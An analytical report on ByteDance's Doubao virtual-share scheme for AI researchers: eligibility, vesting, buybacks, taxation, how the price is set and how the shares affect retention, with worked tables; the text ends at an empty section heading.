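The largest offers came from established American companies. Meta's offers reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder, but offers that large can't have gone to more than a few people. OpenAI's early staff received cash and "profit participation units", whose value depended on the company's future profits and worth. In this respect the units were closer to ByteDance's virtual shares than to ordinary stock.

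Comparing offers in dollars also overstates the American advantage. Recruiters in China and San Francisco told the Financial Times that, after tax and living costs, a Chinese offer can sometimes buy more than one from Silicon Valley. *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 '귀환 가속'*, 이's article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, cites this along with the three recruiters' own figures, according to which they helped more than 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. Housing, children's schooling and distance from family also influenced researchers' choices. Qiao's move to Meta went against this trend and showed that American companies remained a threat to Seed, though they were not certain to get every researcher they wanted.

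How weak ByteDance's ordinary options looked beside equity in a specialist lab depends on how much of the group's value comes from AI. If that fraction is w, then

growth of the group = w × growth of AI + (1 − w) × growth of everything else

The table applies this to three hypothetical cases. Equity that tracked only the AI business would double in value in the first two cases and halve in the third.

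| AI's share of the group's value | AI doubles, the rest is unchanged | AI doubles, the rest falls by 10% | AI halves, the rest rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5% | −4.5% | +7% |
| 10% | +10% | +1% | +4% |
| 20% | +20% | +12% | −2% |

With AI at 5% of the group's value, even a doubling of AI's value would not make up for a 10% fall elsewhere. ByteDance's size also makes large share gains harder. For its shares to double, the company would have to add $550 billion to its $550 billion valuation, whereas Anthropic needed to add only $18 billion to its late-2024 valuation.

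ByteDance's own prices followed the same pattern. Between April and June 2026, the price of its ordinary options rose by 2.6% and the price of Doubao shares by 13.5%, according to DoNews. The gap reflects the company's judgement, not a market valuation.

The ordinary options are safer, as the last column of the table shows. If enthusiasm for AI collapsed, ByteDance's advertising and shopping businesses would still support their value. They look weak mainly to people who expect AI to grow much faster than the rest of ByteDance, and researchers who chose to build its models are more likely than most employees to expect that.

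## How does a Doubao share turn into money?

Employees who are granted Doubao shares get cash by selling them back to ByteDance. They usually have to stay at the company until the shares vest before they can sell. ByteDance has not published the plan's rules, so outsiders know its terms from a social media post by Li Liang, leaked internal notices and a recruitment notice.

### Who is eligible

The plan began in October 2025 as a pilot within Seed. By April 2026, Li was describing Doubao options as part of the pay of all Seed's technical staff. That month's recruitment notice also promised the shares to outstanding interns, but did not explain how an intern could meet a vesting period of several years.

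By the end of August the shares had spread beyond Seed. 凤凰网's *字节调整豆包股价格至17.02美元，并开启现金兑换豆包股窗口* (2026) lists the staff covered:

- In Seed, people in the large-model departments, such as those for pretraining, multimodal models and vision-language models, which process images as well as text.
- In Flow, people who work on the main Doubao app.
- In Volcano Ark, the platform through which Volcano Engine sells access to models, and in similar departments, people whose work depends closely on Seed's models. The article says only that they may have some Doubao shares.

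The list doesn't mention Seed's research groups on robotics or protein structure, although Li had included all of the lab's technical staff. The departments in the article are examples, so it may have left these groups out. Or perhaps all technical staff at Seed get some shares, but the new rules announced in August apply mainly to people who build language and video models.

### Three ways to receive shares

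ByteDance grants some Doubao shares as a regular part of pay. In August it increased these grants, which can now reach about 5% of total pay for some employees. For a hypothetical engineer who earns 2 million yuan a year in total pay, a 5% grant would be worth 100,000 yuan, or about 850 shares at the August price of $17.02 and the exchange rate of the April buyback. The reports don't make clear whether the 5% includes earlier grants.

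Since May, eligible Seed staff have also been able to take their year-end bonus in Doubao shares. The new rules in August also let employees swap part of their other cash pay for shares, up to 20% for some staff at grades L2 and L3, and 25% or 30% for some at L3 and L4. L3 appears in both groups, so the limit must depend on something besides grade. No outlet has reported the limits for more senior staff.

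Accounts differ on what the percentage refers to. 凤凰网 says it caps the proportion of a person's total package that can be in Doubao shares. The Standard says it limits how much cash salary can be converted. The two readings lead to different amounts for the engineer above, who already receives 100,000 yuan in Doubao shares.

| Limit | Cash the engineer could swap if the limit applies to total pay | Cash the engineer could swap if it applies to cash pay |
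|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300,000 yuan | 240,000 yuan |
| 25% | 400,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan |
| 30% | 500,000 yuan | 360,000 yuan |

The Chinese wording suggests that the limit is a percentage of total pay, in which case an engineer with a 30% limit could give up more than 40% of their cash pay. Under either reading, someone who swapped the maximum would depend heavily on one business for their job and much of their savings. The Chinese headline calls the offer a "window", which suggests staff had limited time to decide, but the article doesn't say how long.

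### Li Liang's statement and the case of Guo Daya

The most official description of the scheme is still Li's post of 16 April 2026, which responded to LatePost's story about Guo Daya, a former DeepSeek researcher. According to etnet 經濟通's retelling, LatePost reported that Guo had joined Seed at grade L8 as one of the leaders of its work on AI agents. Alibaba and Tencent had also approached him, and Alibaba had offered to put him in charge of post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. LatePost reported that he chose ByteDance mainly because its research suited him better.

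Li denied that Seed had recently hired anyone for nearly 100 million yuan a year. But what an award eventually pays can differ greatly from what it was worth when the company granted it. Suppose the price of Doubao shares triples over four years, and a recruit's shares then pay 200 million yuan. If the recruit receives the full value of each share, the award was worth about 67 million yuan at the start, or less than 17 million for each year of work. ByteDance could truthfully deny that it had offered 50 million a year, even if a journalist had correctly reported that the recruit might make that much. Li's statement doesn't show that Guo's award was small, because Li described the structure of the pay without giving the number of shares or their grant price.

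Li's remark that the options came with no special conditions is more informative, because it implies that Seed staff have to stay but don't have to reach a set target. AI companies often make vesting depend on research results, such as patents or project milestones, according to *AI企业出海（五）*, a note by Han Kun Law Offices (2026) on employee equity at Chinese AI firms.

### How long the shares take to vest

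Li also wrote that the options vest in full over four years, which seems to conflict with the three-year period ByteDance announced to employees in December 2025. He gave the same four years for ordinary ByteDance options, so the newness of Doubao shares can't explain the difference. He was responding to a story about a new recruit, so he probably wasn't describing only awards from before the change.

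The shorter period may apply only to awards that come with annual bonuses, or Seed may have kept a four-year period under its own pay rules when the rest of the company moved to three. LatePost also reported four years for Guo's Doubao shares. Li disputed LatePost's story but gave the same period, which is good evidence that regular grants of Doubao shares vest over four years.

The number of shares that vest each year is less clear. In *TikTok owner ByteDance allows employees to cash in stock options earlier*, Feng described the schedule that ByteDance adopted for ordinary awards in January 2024. Employees received 20% of an award after one year, 25% during each of the next two years, and 30% during the fourth. After the first year, the shares vested quarterly. The table applies this schedule to an award of 4,000 Doubao shares and compares it with an even three-year schedule.

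| Time since the grant | Vested under the 2024 schedule | Vested in equal parts over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 800 | 1,333 |
| 2 years | 1,800 | 2,667 |
| 3 years | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| 4 years | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Someone who resigned after two years would forfeit 2,200 shares (about $37,000 at the August price) under the four-year schedule and 1,333 shares (about $23,000) under the three-year one.

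Doubao shares may not follow the 2024 schedule exactly. ByteDance held its first buyback on 15 April 2026, about six months after the plan began. Employees would have had shares to sell only if some had vested in less than a year, or if ByteDance had counted time worked before October or allowed sales of unvested shares. If the shares vested quarterly from the start, the earliest holders would have had about an eighth of their award by then.

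Neither the reports on the bonus choice nor those on the cash swap mention a vesting period for the shares that employees take in place of a bonus. This matters because a bonus normally pays for work already done. If the shares vest immediately, the employee risks only a fall in their price. If they vest over four years, an employee who resigns early could also lose money already earned. In that case, someone who exchanged a $50,000 bonus for shares at $13.08 each and left after a quarter had vested would keep shares worth about $16,000 at the August price.

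The monthly grants that some pages confused with Doubao shares were probably a separate award. Deep News' *ByteDance's Seed Division Issues Million-Level Stock Options* (early September 2025) identified them as ordinary ByteDance options, so their 18-month term doesn't show how quickly Doubao shares vest.

### Selling shares back to ByteDance

In the April buyback, an employee who sold 500 Doubao shares at 90.51 yuan each would have received about 45,000 yuan before tax. ByteDance has since raised the price twice, to $14.85 in June and $17.02 in August. It announced the June price in an internal notice and the August price at about the time of a staff briefing. The reports of these increases mention no new buyback. An employee's shares could therefore gain value on paper without the employee being able to sell at the new price.

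The plan's buyback arrangement resembles the one for ordinary options, which suggests two rounds a year. Holders who need money between rounds have to wait for the next one. No outlet has reported that ByteDance must hold a round at any particular time, or said how many shares each person may sell in it.

ByteDance also buys back ordinary options and Doubao shares for somewhat different reasons. Lv (2024), in *ByteDance to Kick Off Staff Options Buyback*, reported that the company bought back ordinary options in March 2024 to strengthen loyalty and to control who would own its equity if it went public. The second reason doesn't apply to Doubao shares, because they give holders no ownership. ByteDance buys them back mainly because staff would have little reason to value an award they could never turn into cash.

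A stock market listing is unlikely to help holders soon. ByteDance has a deadline to go public or let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes. In a letter to investors reported in November 2026, it proposed extending that deadline by four years to 11 December 2030, according to The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation*. Doubao shares granted in late 2026 would finish vesting at about the same time. Even an earlier listing would help holders only if ByteDance converted their virtual shares into real ones.

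### Is it a share or an option?

The Chinese name, 豆包股, means "Doubao share", but Li called the award an option and other accounts call it a virtual share. A short 凤凰网 article in June used both "Doubao share" and "Doubao option". The choice of word matters mainly because ByteDance hasn't published the payout formula.

Suppose an employee takes a $50,000 bonus in Doubao shares at $13.08 each and receives about 3,820 units. If each unit pays its full value, the total is about $65,000 at the August price of $17.02. If the units are options with a grant price of $13.08, each pays only the $3.94 increase, for a total of about $15,000.

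| Later price | 3,820 full-value shares | 3,820 options with a grant price of $13.08 |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $38,000 | $0 |
| $13.08 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $17.02 | $65,000 | $15,000 |
| $26.16 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

With options, the share price would have to double before the employee got back the $50,000. Few people would give up cash for that. ByteDance could make the exchange fairer by giving more options for each dollar. If it valued one option at 40% of the share price, for example, the same bonus would buy about 9,560 options, which would pay around $38,000 at a share price of $17.02 and $125,000 at $26.16. No account of the bonus choice mentions such a conversion, so the units that staff take instead of cash are probably full-value shares.

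Regular grants could work differently. GMT8 Press' *Byte implements the "Bean Bag Stock" incentive plan* (2025), a machine-translated news item from early November ("bean bag" is a literal rendering of Doubao), reported that ByteDance would grant the first Doubao shares at a very favourable price. The April recruitment notice also praised the grant price. A low price would matter to employees if they had to pay it later, as with an option. But it would also matter if the shares were free, because the company would need a price to convert an award of, say, 100,000 yuan into a number of shares, and a lower price would give the employee more of them.

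Li's use of "option" is weaker evidence than it seems, because reports about ByteDance use the word loosely. In June, 凤凰网 gave the price of a ByteDance option as $235.50, but that was the value of the underlying share, not what an employee would gain after paying the grant price. Li may have been using the company's everyday name for any equity award.

How much ByteDance has promised to pay also depends on whether the shares are full-value shares or options. Its November letter included plans to offer AI division staff 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business. At $17.02 each, full-value shares would be worth about $5.1 billion in total. If they were options with a grant price of $17.02, ByteDance would owe nothing unless the price rose, and would owe $1.5 billion if it rose by $5.

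### How China taxes the payout

China taxes employees' gains from equity awards mainly as wages, at rates from 3% to 45%, but offers concessions for some kinds of award. In 2023 the Ministry of Finance and the State Taxation Administration extended the concession for listed companies' awards to the end of 2027, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 600/2023* (2023). ByteDance is not listed, so its staff cannot use this concession.

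A separate 2016 rule, Circular 101, lets employees of unlisted companies postpone tax until they sell their equity, according to Han Kun's guide to the rule. Without it, they pay wage tax when they exercise an option and a further 20% on any later gain. But the circular covers restricted shares and share options from companies resident in China, according to KPMG (2016). Doubao shares may not qualify, because they give the holder no equity. It also isn't public which ByteDance company issues them, and many Chinese technology groups issue employee awards through a parent company in the Cayman Islands.

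The payout would then most likely count as wages. Listed companies' stock appreciation rights pay employees the rise in a share price. The tax authority already treats cash payments from these rights as wages, and the employer withholds the tax when it pays. Hainan's tax bureau also classified gains on unlisted companies' options as wages in 2015, according to an earlier KPMG tax alert. If the $65,000 in the example above fell entirely within the top bracket, the employee would keep about $36,000.

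Employees who take a bonus in shares could also lose a tax advantage. A 2018 notice from the Ministry of Finance and the State Taxation Administration let residents pay tax on a year-end bonus separately from their other income, at a rate based on one twelfth of the bonus. This often lowers the tax for people with high salaries, and the government has extended it past its original 2021 end date. A later payout from Doubao shares might not qualify as a year-end bonus. If tax were instead due when employees chose the shares, they would have to pay it before receiving any cash. Seed's staff in Singapore and the United States face different rules.

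### Terms that are not public

Besides the formula, the plan document would settle other points that affect what a holder receives, such as whether Doubao shares expire. An employee who can sell only when ByteDance opens a buyback could lose an award that expired between rounds, or feel pressure to accept a low price in the last round before it expired.

Nobody has reported what happens if the share price falls. ByteDance could lower the grant price of existing options, give staff additional shares or do nothing. Employees who gave up a bonus or salary for the shares have the most at stake, and no report mentions a guaranteed minimum price or a right to change the shares back into cash.

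The rules for employees who leave are also unknown. They would normally forfeit unvested shares, but ByteDance might let them keep vested ones, require them to sell immediately or pay them less than current staff, as it has done with ordinary options. If the rules are strict, an employee who leaves could lose much more than their unvested shares.

Disputes over such terms are common in China. Han Kun notes that Beijing's First Intermediate Court and the courts under it concluded 334 civil cases about equity awards between 2019 and March 2023. Companies often try to keep these disputes out of Chinese courts by issuing awards through a foreign company, under a contract that requires foreign arbitration. Chinese courts have increasingly heard the disputes despite such contracts when an award is really part of an employee's pay.

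Li's description of Doubao options as a standard part of technical staff's pay would help an employee bringing a claim in China. But the voluntary bonus choice could help ByteDance, because courts are more likely to respect the contract when employees could have declined the award without losing anything. The law remains unsettled. A 2023 draft interpretation by the Supreme People's Court would have classified disputes over equity given as pay as labour disputes, but the court left that provision out of the version that took effect in September 2025.

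## How is the price set, and were the shares cheap?

ByteDance sets the price of Doubao shares and is their only known buyer. By its own figures, the price rose by about 70% between late 2025 and the end of August 2026, while the price of its ordinary options rose by 20%. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, the $13 price in May was low compared with the valuations of rival Chinese labs. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it because the total number of Doubao shares is not publicly known.

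### The two price series

| Date | Doubao share | ByteDance option |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $10 | $200.41 |
| April 2026 | $13.08 | $229.50 |
| June 2026 | $14.85 | $229.50 or $235.50 |
| End of August to early September 2026 | $17.02 | $241.35 |
| Rise over the whole period | about 70% | 20% |

The August price of a Doubao share is the latest made public. 凤凰网 and the business newspaper Yicai reported it on the same day. Yicai's item appears in 东方财富网's *字节跳动上调豆包股价近15%* (2026).

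Sources disagree on the June price of ordinary options. 凤凰网 gave $235.50, and so did DoNews six days later, perhaps copying it. IT之家's *字节今年第二次上调期权价格* (2026) reported on 2 September that ByteDance had just raised the price from $229.50 to $241.35, its second change of the year after the one in April. 凤凰网's own August article also treats the April rise as the most recent. The June figure is therefore probably a mistake, in which case the price did not rise between April and June. Either way, it rose 20% over the whole period.

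The 70% rise is less reliable because it starts from a different kind of price. DoNews calls the $10 a grant price, while $13.08 is what ByteDance paid to buy back shares. If ByteDance set the first grant price below its own estimate of the shares' value to make the awards attractive, part of the 31% rise by April came from the end of that discount. The 30% rise between April and August is a safer measure of how much ByteDance's view of the business improved.

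Even on that measure, Doubao shares rose much more than ordinary options. 凤凰网 said they grew about twice as much, but it compared the Doubao shares' rise from April to August with the options' rise over the previous six months. Between April and early September, the options rose by only 5%, about a sixth as much as the Doubao shares.

A buyback has been reported for only one of the Doubao prices, $13.08, whereas ByteDance has bought ordinary options at $200.41, $229.50 and, in October 2026, $241.35.

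### A price with one buyer

No market sets the Doubao price, and ByteDance has not published a formula for it. A rise could reflect better sales, more optimism about the future or ByteDance's wish to stop people from leaving.

For an employee with full-value shares, the price level hardly matters by itself. An award worth A dollars at a grant price of P₀ contains A/P₀ shares. If the employee later sells them all at P₁, the payout is

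A × P₁ / P₀

A $10,000 award contains 1,000 shares at $10 each, or 100 shares at $100 each. If the price then rises by 70%, both are worth $17,000. A price of $13 is therefore no more of a bargain than a price of $130. The employee's return depends on the ratio of the later price to the price at the award, and ByteDance sets both.

This makes it hard to learn much from early holders' gains. In early April, Huanqiu called the grant price a very good deal, and two weeks later ByteDance bought shares back for 31% more than its first grant price. But ByteDance could have produced the same gain by setting a lower grant price or a higher buyback price. The gain is evidence that the award was generous, but it is little help in judging whether the AI business was worth more than the company had stated.

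ByteDance has reasons to set the price both high and low. A higher price increases the value of the unvested equity that an employee would lose by leaving, and it takes no cash until the next buyback. But ByteDance then has to pay more for each share it buys. Accounting rules also generally require companies to treat such promises of cash as a debt and revalue it when the price changes, so a rise can reduce reported profit long before any payment. Li Liang gave equity as the main reason for the fall in ByteDance's 2025 profit.

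A company that sets its own share price can also pay different people different amounts for the same thing. In the April 2026 buyback, current staff received $229.50 for each ordinary option and former staff $201.96, or 12% less, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節啟動新一輪回購 最新估值破6000億美元*. In October, people who had recently left because of business changes got the full price. ByteDance could do the same with Doubao shares, in which case people thinking of leaving would learn little from the official price about what they would receive.

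ByteDance limits how much staff can sell as well. Its October letter to employees, which 凤凰网 summarised, set these rules for ordinary options:

| Type of award | Portion that staff can sell |
|---|---|
| Part of the regular pay package | 50% of each batch once it vests, and 10% more after each further year |
| For performance, granted before 2026 | 100% of each batch once it vests |
| For performance, granted from 2026 | 55% of each batch once it vests, and 15% more after each further year |
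| Bonus taken as options | 50% one year after the first vesting date, and 100% after two years |

According to the letter, options granted on joining vest over about five years, a year longer than Li had described for Seed. Each batch then takes another five years to become fully sellable, so a new employee might have to wait about ten years to sell the last of the award. If similar limits apply to Doubao shares, staff will depend on ByteDance's future prices long after vesting.

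### Outside checks on the price

Many unlisted companies have less freedom to set the price. In the United States, a private company that grants options normally pays an outside appraiser to value its ordinary shares at least once a year. Section 409A of the tax code penalises employees whose options have a grant price below the shares' fair value, and the tax authority generally accepts an independent appraisal as evidence of that value. The rule discourages companies from setting grant prices too low, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy the shares at the appraised price.

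American employee stock ownership plans, a type of retirement plan, protect staff more directly. An independent appraiser must value an unlisted company's shares every year, and employees who leave can generally require the company to buy theirs at that value. Other companies, such as OpenAI, have let staff sell shares to outside investors, who were free to refuse the price. There are no reports of an appraiser or an outside buyer for Doubao shares.

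Outside buyers have paid well above the company's own price for ByteDance's ordinary shares. In November 2025 the venture firm Capital Today bought a block at a valuation of $480 billion, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). That was roughly 45% more than the price ByteDance had just offered its staff, which valued the group at about $330 billion.

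Later valuations were higher, but they are weaker evidence because they came from sales still under negotiation. In February 2026, the investment firm General Atlantic wanted to sell part of its stake at a company valuation of $550 billion, according to Income Magazine's *ByteDance, evaluată la 550 de miliarde de dolari, în creștere puternică*. The same article mentions another investor's fund taking over stakes at a valuation of only $350 billion to $370 billion. In the spring, bids for a founding shareholder's stake valued the company at more than $600 billion. By November, the highest secondary transactions valued it at close to $500 billion, according to The Business Times, while ByteDance offered to buy shares from investors at a valuation of about $400 billion.

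钛媒体's *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, an opinion piece, argues that ByteDance deliberately keeps its official share price low so that shareholders don't expect more than its profits can support. If ByteDance takes the same approach to its AI business, Doubao shares could be worth more than their official price. But ByteDance also has a motive to value them less cautiously, because it uses them to compete for researchers. Without an outside sale, there is no way to tell which motive has had more influence.

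### The missing share count

A company's total value is its price per share multiplied by its number of shares. The 2025 buyback figures imply that the group had about 1.65 billion shares, and the November 2026 price of $241.35 and valuation of $400 billion imply almost the same number.

The price is the only public figure for Doubao shares. The one published valuation that might correspond to it is $5 billion, which Particle.news linked to Seed's monthly awards of September 2025. At $10 a share, a $5 billion business would have 500 million shares.

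That total fits poorly with ByteDance's later plan to offer staff 300 million shares. If the 300 million came out of the 500 million, employees would have a claim on 60% of the value of the AI business. If ByteDance created them on top of the 500 million, they would still make up 37.5% of the resulting 800 million. Start-ups commonly set aside 10% to 20% of their shares for staff, and ByteDance has less reason than a start-up to be generous, because it is paying for the chips.

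The $5 billion could have been the value of a narrower business or of an earlier award unrelated to Doubao shares, or it could be wrong. The table shows how much the valuation depends on the missing number.

| Total number of Doubao shares | 300 million as a percentage of the total | Value of the business at $13.08 | Value at $17.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 60% | $6.5 billion | $8.5 billion |
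| 800 million | 37.5% | $10.5 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 1.65 billion | 18% | $21.6 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 3 billion | 10% | $39.2 billion | $51.1 billion |
| 6 billion | 5% | $78.5 billion | $102.1 billion |

The 1.65 billion row assumes that ByteDance created one Doubao share for each ordinary share. This would have been simple, but there is no evidence that the company did so. There may also be no fixed total. A virtual share is a contract, so ByteDance could have started the price at $10 and moved it up or down like an index.

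### Seed beside its rivals

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is the clearest comparison because it was also unlisted. Its valuation was $4.3 billion in November 2025 and was set to pass $20 billion with a funding round in May 2026, according to *豆包激進收費掀國內AI商業化浪潮，新銳估值降溫大型AI股可部署* (馬, 2026). Zhipu and MiniMax were each worth about $6.5 billion at their January 2026 IPO prices, and both rose sharply afterwards. There is no similar figure for DeepSeek in 2025 because it relied on funding from its parent, a hedge fund, and had not sold shares to outside investors.

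A valuation of $5 billion would therefore have made Seed worth roughly as much as these companies in late 2025. By May, Moonshot's valuation had more than quadrupled, while the price of a Doubao share had risen by about 30%. If Seed and Moonshot had started at the same valuation, Seed's staff were getting shares in a business that ByteDance valued at about a third of Moonshot's valuation.

The claim can also be tested without relying on the $5 billion. At $13 a share, ByteDance valued its AI business below Moonshot's $20 billion only if there were fewer than about 1.54 billion Doubao shares. With that many shares, the planned 300 million would be just under 20% of the total, near the top of the usual range for staff. The available evidence therefore fits a valuation either above or below Moonshot's. The people who spoke to the Financial Times may have known the total number of shares, but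 the retellings don't include it.

Even a valuation above Moonshot's could have been low for ByteDance's model business. In July 2026 the business had annualised revenue of $4 billion, more than all other Chinese model companies combined, according to 世界新聞網's *字節跳動重組AI及ToB業務 涉豆包、火山引擎等*. Moonshot's revenue must therefore have been below $4 billion, probably far below, so investors had valued the company at more than five times its annual revenue. Even at five times revenue, ByteDance's model business would be worth $20 billion. By this standard, the shares were very cheap if there were only 500 million of them, and may have been cheap even if there were 2 or 3 billion.

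But investors may have been paying too much for the rivals. One analyst told 馬 that investors had become less keen on new AI companies since January and February and might doubt Moonshot's valuation. Semafor reported that Chinese technology stocks fell sharply in July because the companies had made so little profit from their progress.

A low valuation also helps holders of Doubao shares less than ordinary investors. When a listed share is too cheap, other investors can buy it and push the price up. Nobody can do this with Doubao shares, so employees profit from a low starting price only if ByteDance later decides to raise it. A researcher therefore has reason to value them below equity in Moonshot, even if both businesses had the same prospects.

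### What could justify a rising price

ByteDance's Doubao models processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, twice as many as three months earlier, according to DoNews, and more than 180 trillion by June. The research firm IDC estimated that customers of all China's public clouds used 537 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, according to Huanqiu. The Doubao models now process that many in three days, though their total also includes use by ByteDance's own apps.

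The chatbot also grew, from 227 million monthly users in December to 345 million in March. In the first quarter, the average user opened it about 55 times a month.

Sales to businesses matter more for the share price, because those customers pay for what they use. IDC estimates that Volcano Engine handled 49% of the use of large models on China's public clouds in the first half of 2025. Semafor reported in July 2026 that ByteDance had the highest projected annual AI revenue among its Chinese peers. The $4 billion projection is based on customers' average consumption in July, so revenue over a full year may be higher or lower.

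ByteDance raised the Doubao share price by 13.5% between April and June, while daily token usage grew by about 50% between March and June. This makes it less likely that the company inflated the price to please staff. However, usage is only a rough guide to value, because a company can double it by charging less for its product or giving it away.

### The chatbot's small revenue

ByteDance offers most of Doubao's service for free. In the first half of 2026, more than 200 million people used the app each day, but it earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mainly from shopping commissions, according to LatePost reporting relayed by DoNews. LatePost estimated that computing for the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day by May. It based this on Volcano Engine's public prices, the profit margin on the Doubao models and users' habits, so the estimate could be far from the true figure. But the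 app would lose money even if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate.

Paid plans could narrow the gap. In early May, ByteDance listed three of them in Apple's app store, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. If computing costs 30 million yuan a day, or 900 million a month, about 13 million people, or between 6% and 7% of daily users, would have to buy the cheapest plan to cover it. The real number would be higher, because the paid features, such as making slides, analysing data and producing film, use a lot of computing power.

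It may be hard to persuade that many people to pay. The plans became the most discussed topic on the social network Weibo on 4 May, and many users doubted that a chatbot that often gave wrong answers was worth the money. Baidu and Alibaba still offered their chatbots for free. Some analysts welcomed the plans, though, and 馬 cites the bank Nomura's view that the whole industry will eventually move to subscriptions.

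ByteDance has also begun to shift resources from consumer products to business customers. LatePost dates the change to a visit by senior executives to Anthropic. It could benefit holders of Doubao shares, because business customers pay each time they use a model, while free chatbot users mostly add to costs.

This revenue is still small compared with the group's spending on AI. Caixin put the 2026 budget at about $23 billion, and Lidovky.cz's *Nejbohatší Číňan bohatne. Zakladatel TikToku je druhým nejbohatším mužem Asie*, citing Bloomberg, later put planned investment at up to $70 billion. Annualised revenue of $4 billion would cover 17% of the lower figure and 6% of the higher one. The spending has reduced the whole group's profits. 钛媒体 puts the group's net profit margin at 16.7% for the first half of 2026, down from 21% in 2024.

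A business that loses money can still be worth a great deal if investors expect large profits later. For Seed, those profits may be years away. According to 钛媒体, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would catch up with the most advanced AI in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The first Doubao shares were granted in late 2025 and vest over four years, so they would fully vest around the start of that period.

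The Doubao price depends on which of these costs ByteDance counts. Its models also run inside Douyin, its video editor and its advertising systems, and DoNews notes that an independent Doubao would need new prices for this internal use. ByteDance has to make similar choices when it values the AI business for its staff. The business could look profitable if ByteDance credits it with what Douyin would pay an outside supplier and leaves the cost of chips with the group, but it would show a heavy loss if ByteDance charges it for every chip and counts only outside customers.

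## Do such shares keep researchers from leaving?

Doubao shares make it more expensive to hire someone away from Seed, because a rival has to compensate that person for the shares they would lose. But studies of employee stock options suggest that such awards mostly delay departures. Turnover falls while the options vest and rises again afterwards. Nobody has published a count of departures from Seed since April 2026, and the lab has changed in so many other ways that even a good count would be weak evidence of the shares' effect.

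### What a researcher loses by leaving

Suppose ByteDance granted a Seed researcher 40,000 Doubao shares in October 2025 at $10 each, vesting in equal yearly parts over four years. A year later, 10,000 have vested and the price is $17.02. A researcher who resigns then forfeits the other 30,000. They are worth about $511,000 if each pays its full value, or $211,000 if they are options that pay only the rise since the grant. In general, the unvested balance is worth

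N × (1 − t/T) × V

where N is the number of shares granted, t is the time served, T is the vesting period and V is what one share would pay today ($17.02 or $7.02 in the example).

| Years served | Unvested shares | Full-value shares at $17.02 | Options at $17.02 | Full-value shares at $9 | Options at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | $511,000 | $211,000 | $270,000 | $0 |
| 2 | 20,000 | $340,000 | $140,000 | $180,000 | $0 |
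| 3 | 10,000 | $170,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| 4 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The balance shrinks each year even if the price stays the same. The price would have to rise by half, to about $25.50, for full-value shares still to be worth $511,000 after two years. A fall in the price is worse for options, which give nobody a reason to stay once the price is below $10.

ByteDance can replenish a researcher's unvested shares with new grants. If the researcher received 10,000 shares every year instead of 40,000 at once, about 25,000 would be unvested just after each grant from the fourth year on. The plan for 300 million more shares, which The Business Times linked to efforts to recruit and retain AI staff, would allow much larger grants. Split evenly among 2,000 people, it would give each 150,000 shares, worth about $2.6 million at the August price if the shares pay out their full value.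 The real average may be lower, because the AI division probably includes many people outside Seed.

### What a rival has to pay

A rival can cancel out the loss with a signing award. It could, for example, give the researcher $511,000 of its own shares, vesting over the next three years. The researcher would then lose nothing on paper by moving, and the unvested shares would discourage them from leaving the rival. A cash award would cost the rival the same amount, but the researcher could soon leave with the money unless the contract required repayment.

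The balance in this example would not outweigh the offers Tencent reportedly made. If the researcher earns 2 million yuan a year in cash, doubling that salary adds about $870,000 over three years. A larger grant would change the result, and Seed's most senior people presumably have much larger ones.

A rival may not have to match the full $511,000, because the researcher can't be sure of receiving it. If the researcher has a 10% chance each year of losing the job before the next shares vest, they can expect to keep about 24,400 of the 30,000 shares, worth $415,000. If they also value Doubao shares at 20% less than the official price, because ByteDance decides when to buy them, they might accept $332,000 of Tencent stock.

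In *Employee Stock Options*, a literature review for a Swedish government agency, Chen (2025) describes a survey of 77 mid-level managers and 111 future entry-level managers. The lower-level managers consistently valued their options above the price given by the standard formula. If Seed's researchers are optimistic enough to value their unvested shares above the official price, a rival that pays that price could still fail to attract them.

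Employees risk being dismissed before an award vests, because their employer saves money if they leave before then. A former employee of the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu said the company dismissed him in 2020, eight days before half of his options would have vested. A person close to the company put the vesting date about two months after he left, according to TechNode's *Xiaohongshu faces renewed dispute over employee stock option vesting* (2026). Another former employee settled a similar dispute for 660,000 yuan.

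Chambers' *Employee Incentives 2025* (2025), a legal guide, notes that Chinese courts are handling a growing number of disputes over awards that had not vested when an employee left. Chambers' *Employee Incentives 2026* (2026) adds that employers in China often make vesting depend on good conduct and continued service. Li Liang's assurance that Seed's options come with no special conditions may therefore matter to recruits, although it is unclear whether it rules out a misconduct clause.

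### Lower prices for former staff

Leaving can also reduce what an employee gets for shares that have already vested. In April 2026, ByteDance priced former staff's ordinary options 12% below current staff's. The percentage increases that 聯合新聞網 gives for that round imply that the gap was 10% in the previous one. For someone with 5,000 vested options, the April discount of $27.54 each came to about $138,000.

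The headline of 凤凰网's report on the October buyback says former employees get no discount, but the article supports this only for people who had recently left because of business changes. It doesn't give a price for people who resigned, the group a retention scheme is meant to influence.

No outlet has reported a separate price for former holders of Doubao shares. A 12% discount would reduce the August price from $17.02 to $14.98. The researcher in the example would then receive about $20,000 less for the 10,000 vested shares, which is small compared with the loss of the unvested ones.

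The discount would matter more after all the shares had vested, because it could still discourage people from leaving. Staff could avoid it by selling before they resigned, but only within ByteDance's limits. If Doubao shares followed the rule for options from the regular pay package (staff can sell half of each batch at vesting and 10% more each year), the researcher could have sold at most 26,000 of the 40,000 shares when the last batch vested. A 12% discount on the other 14,000 would cost about $29,000.

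### Studies of options and turnover

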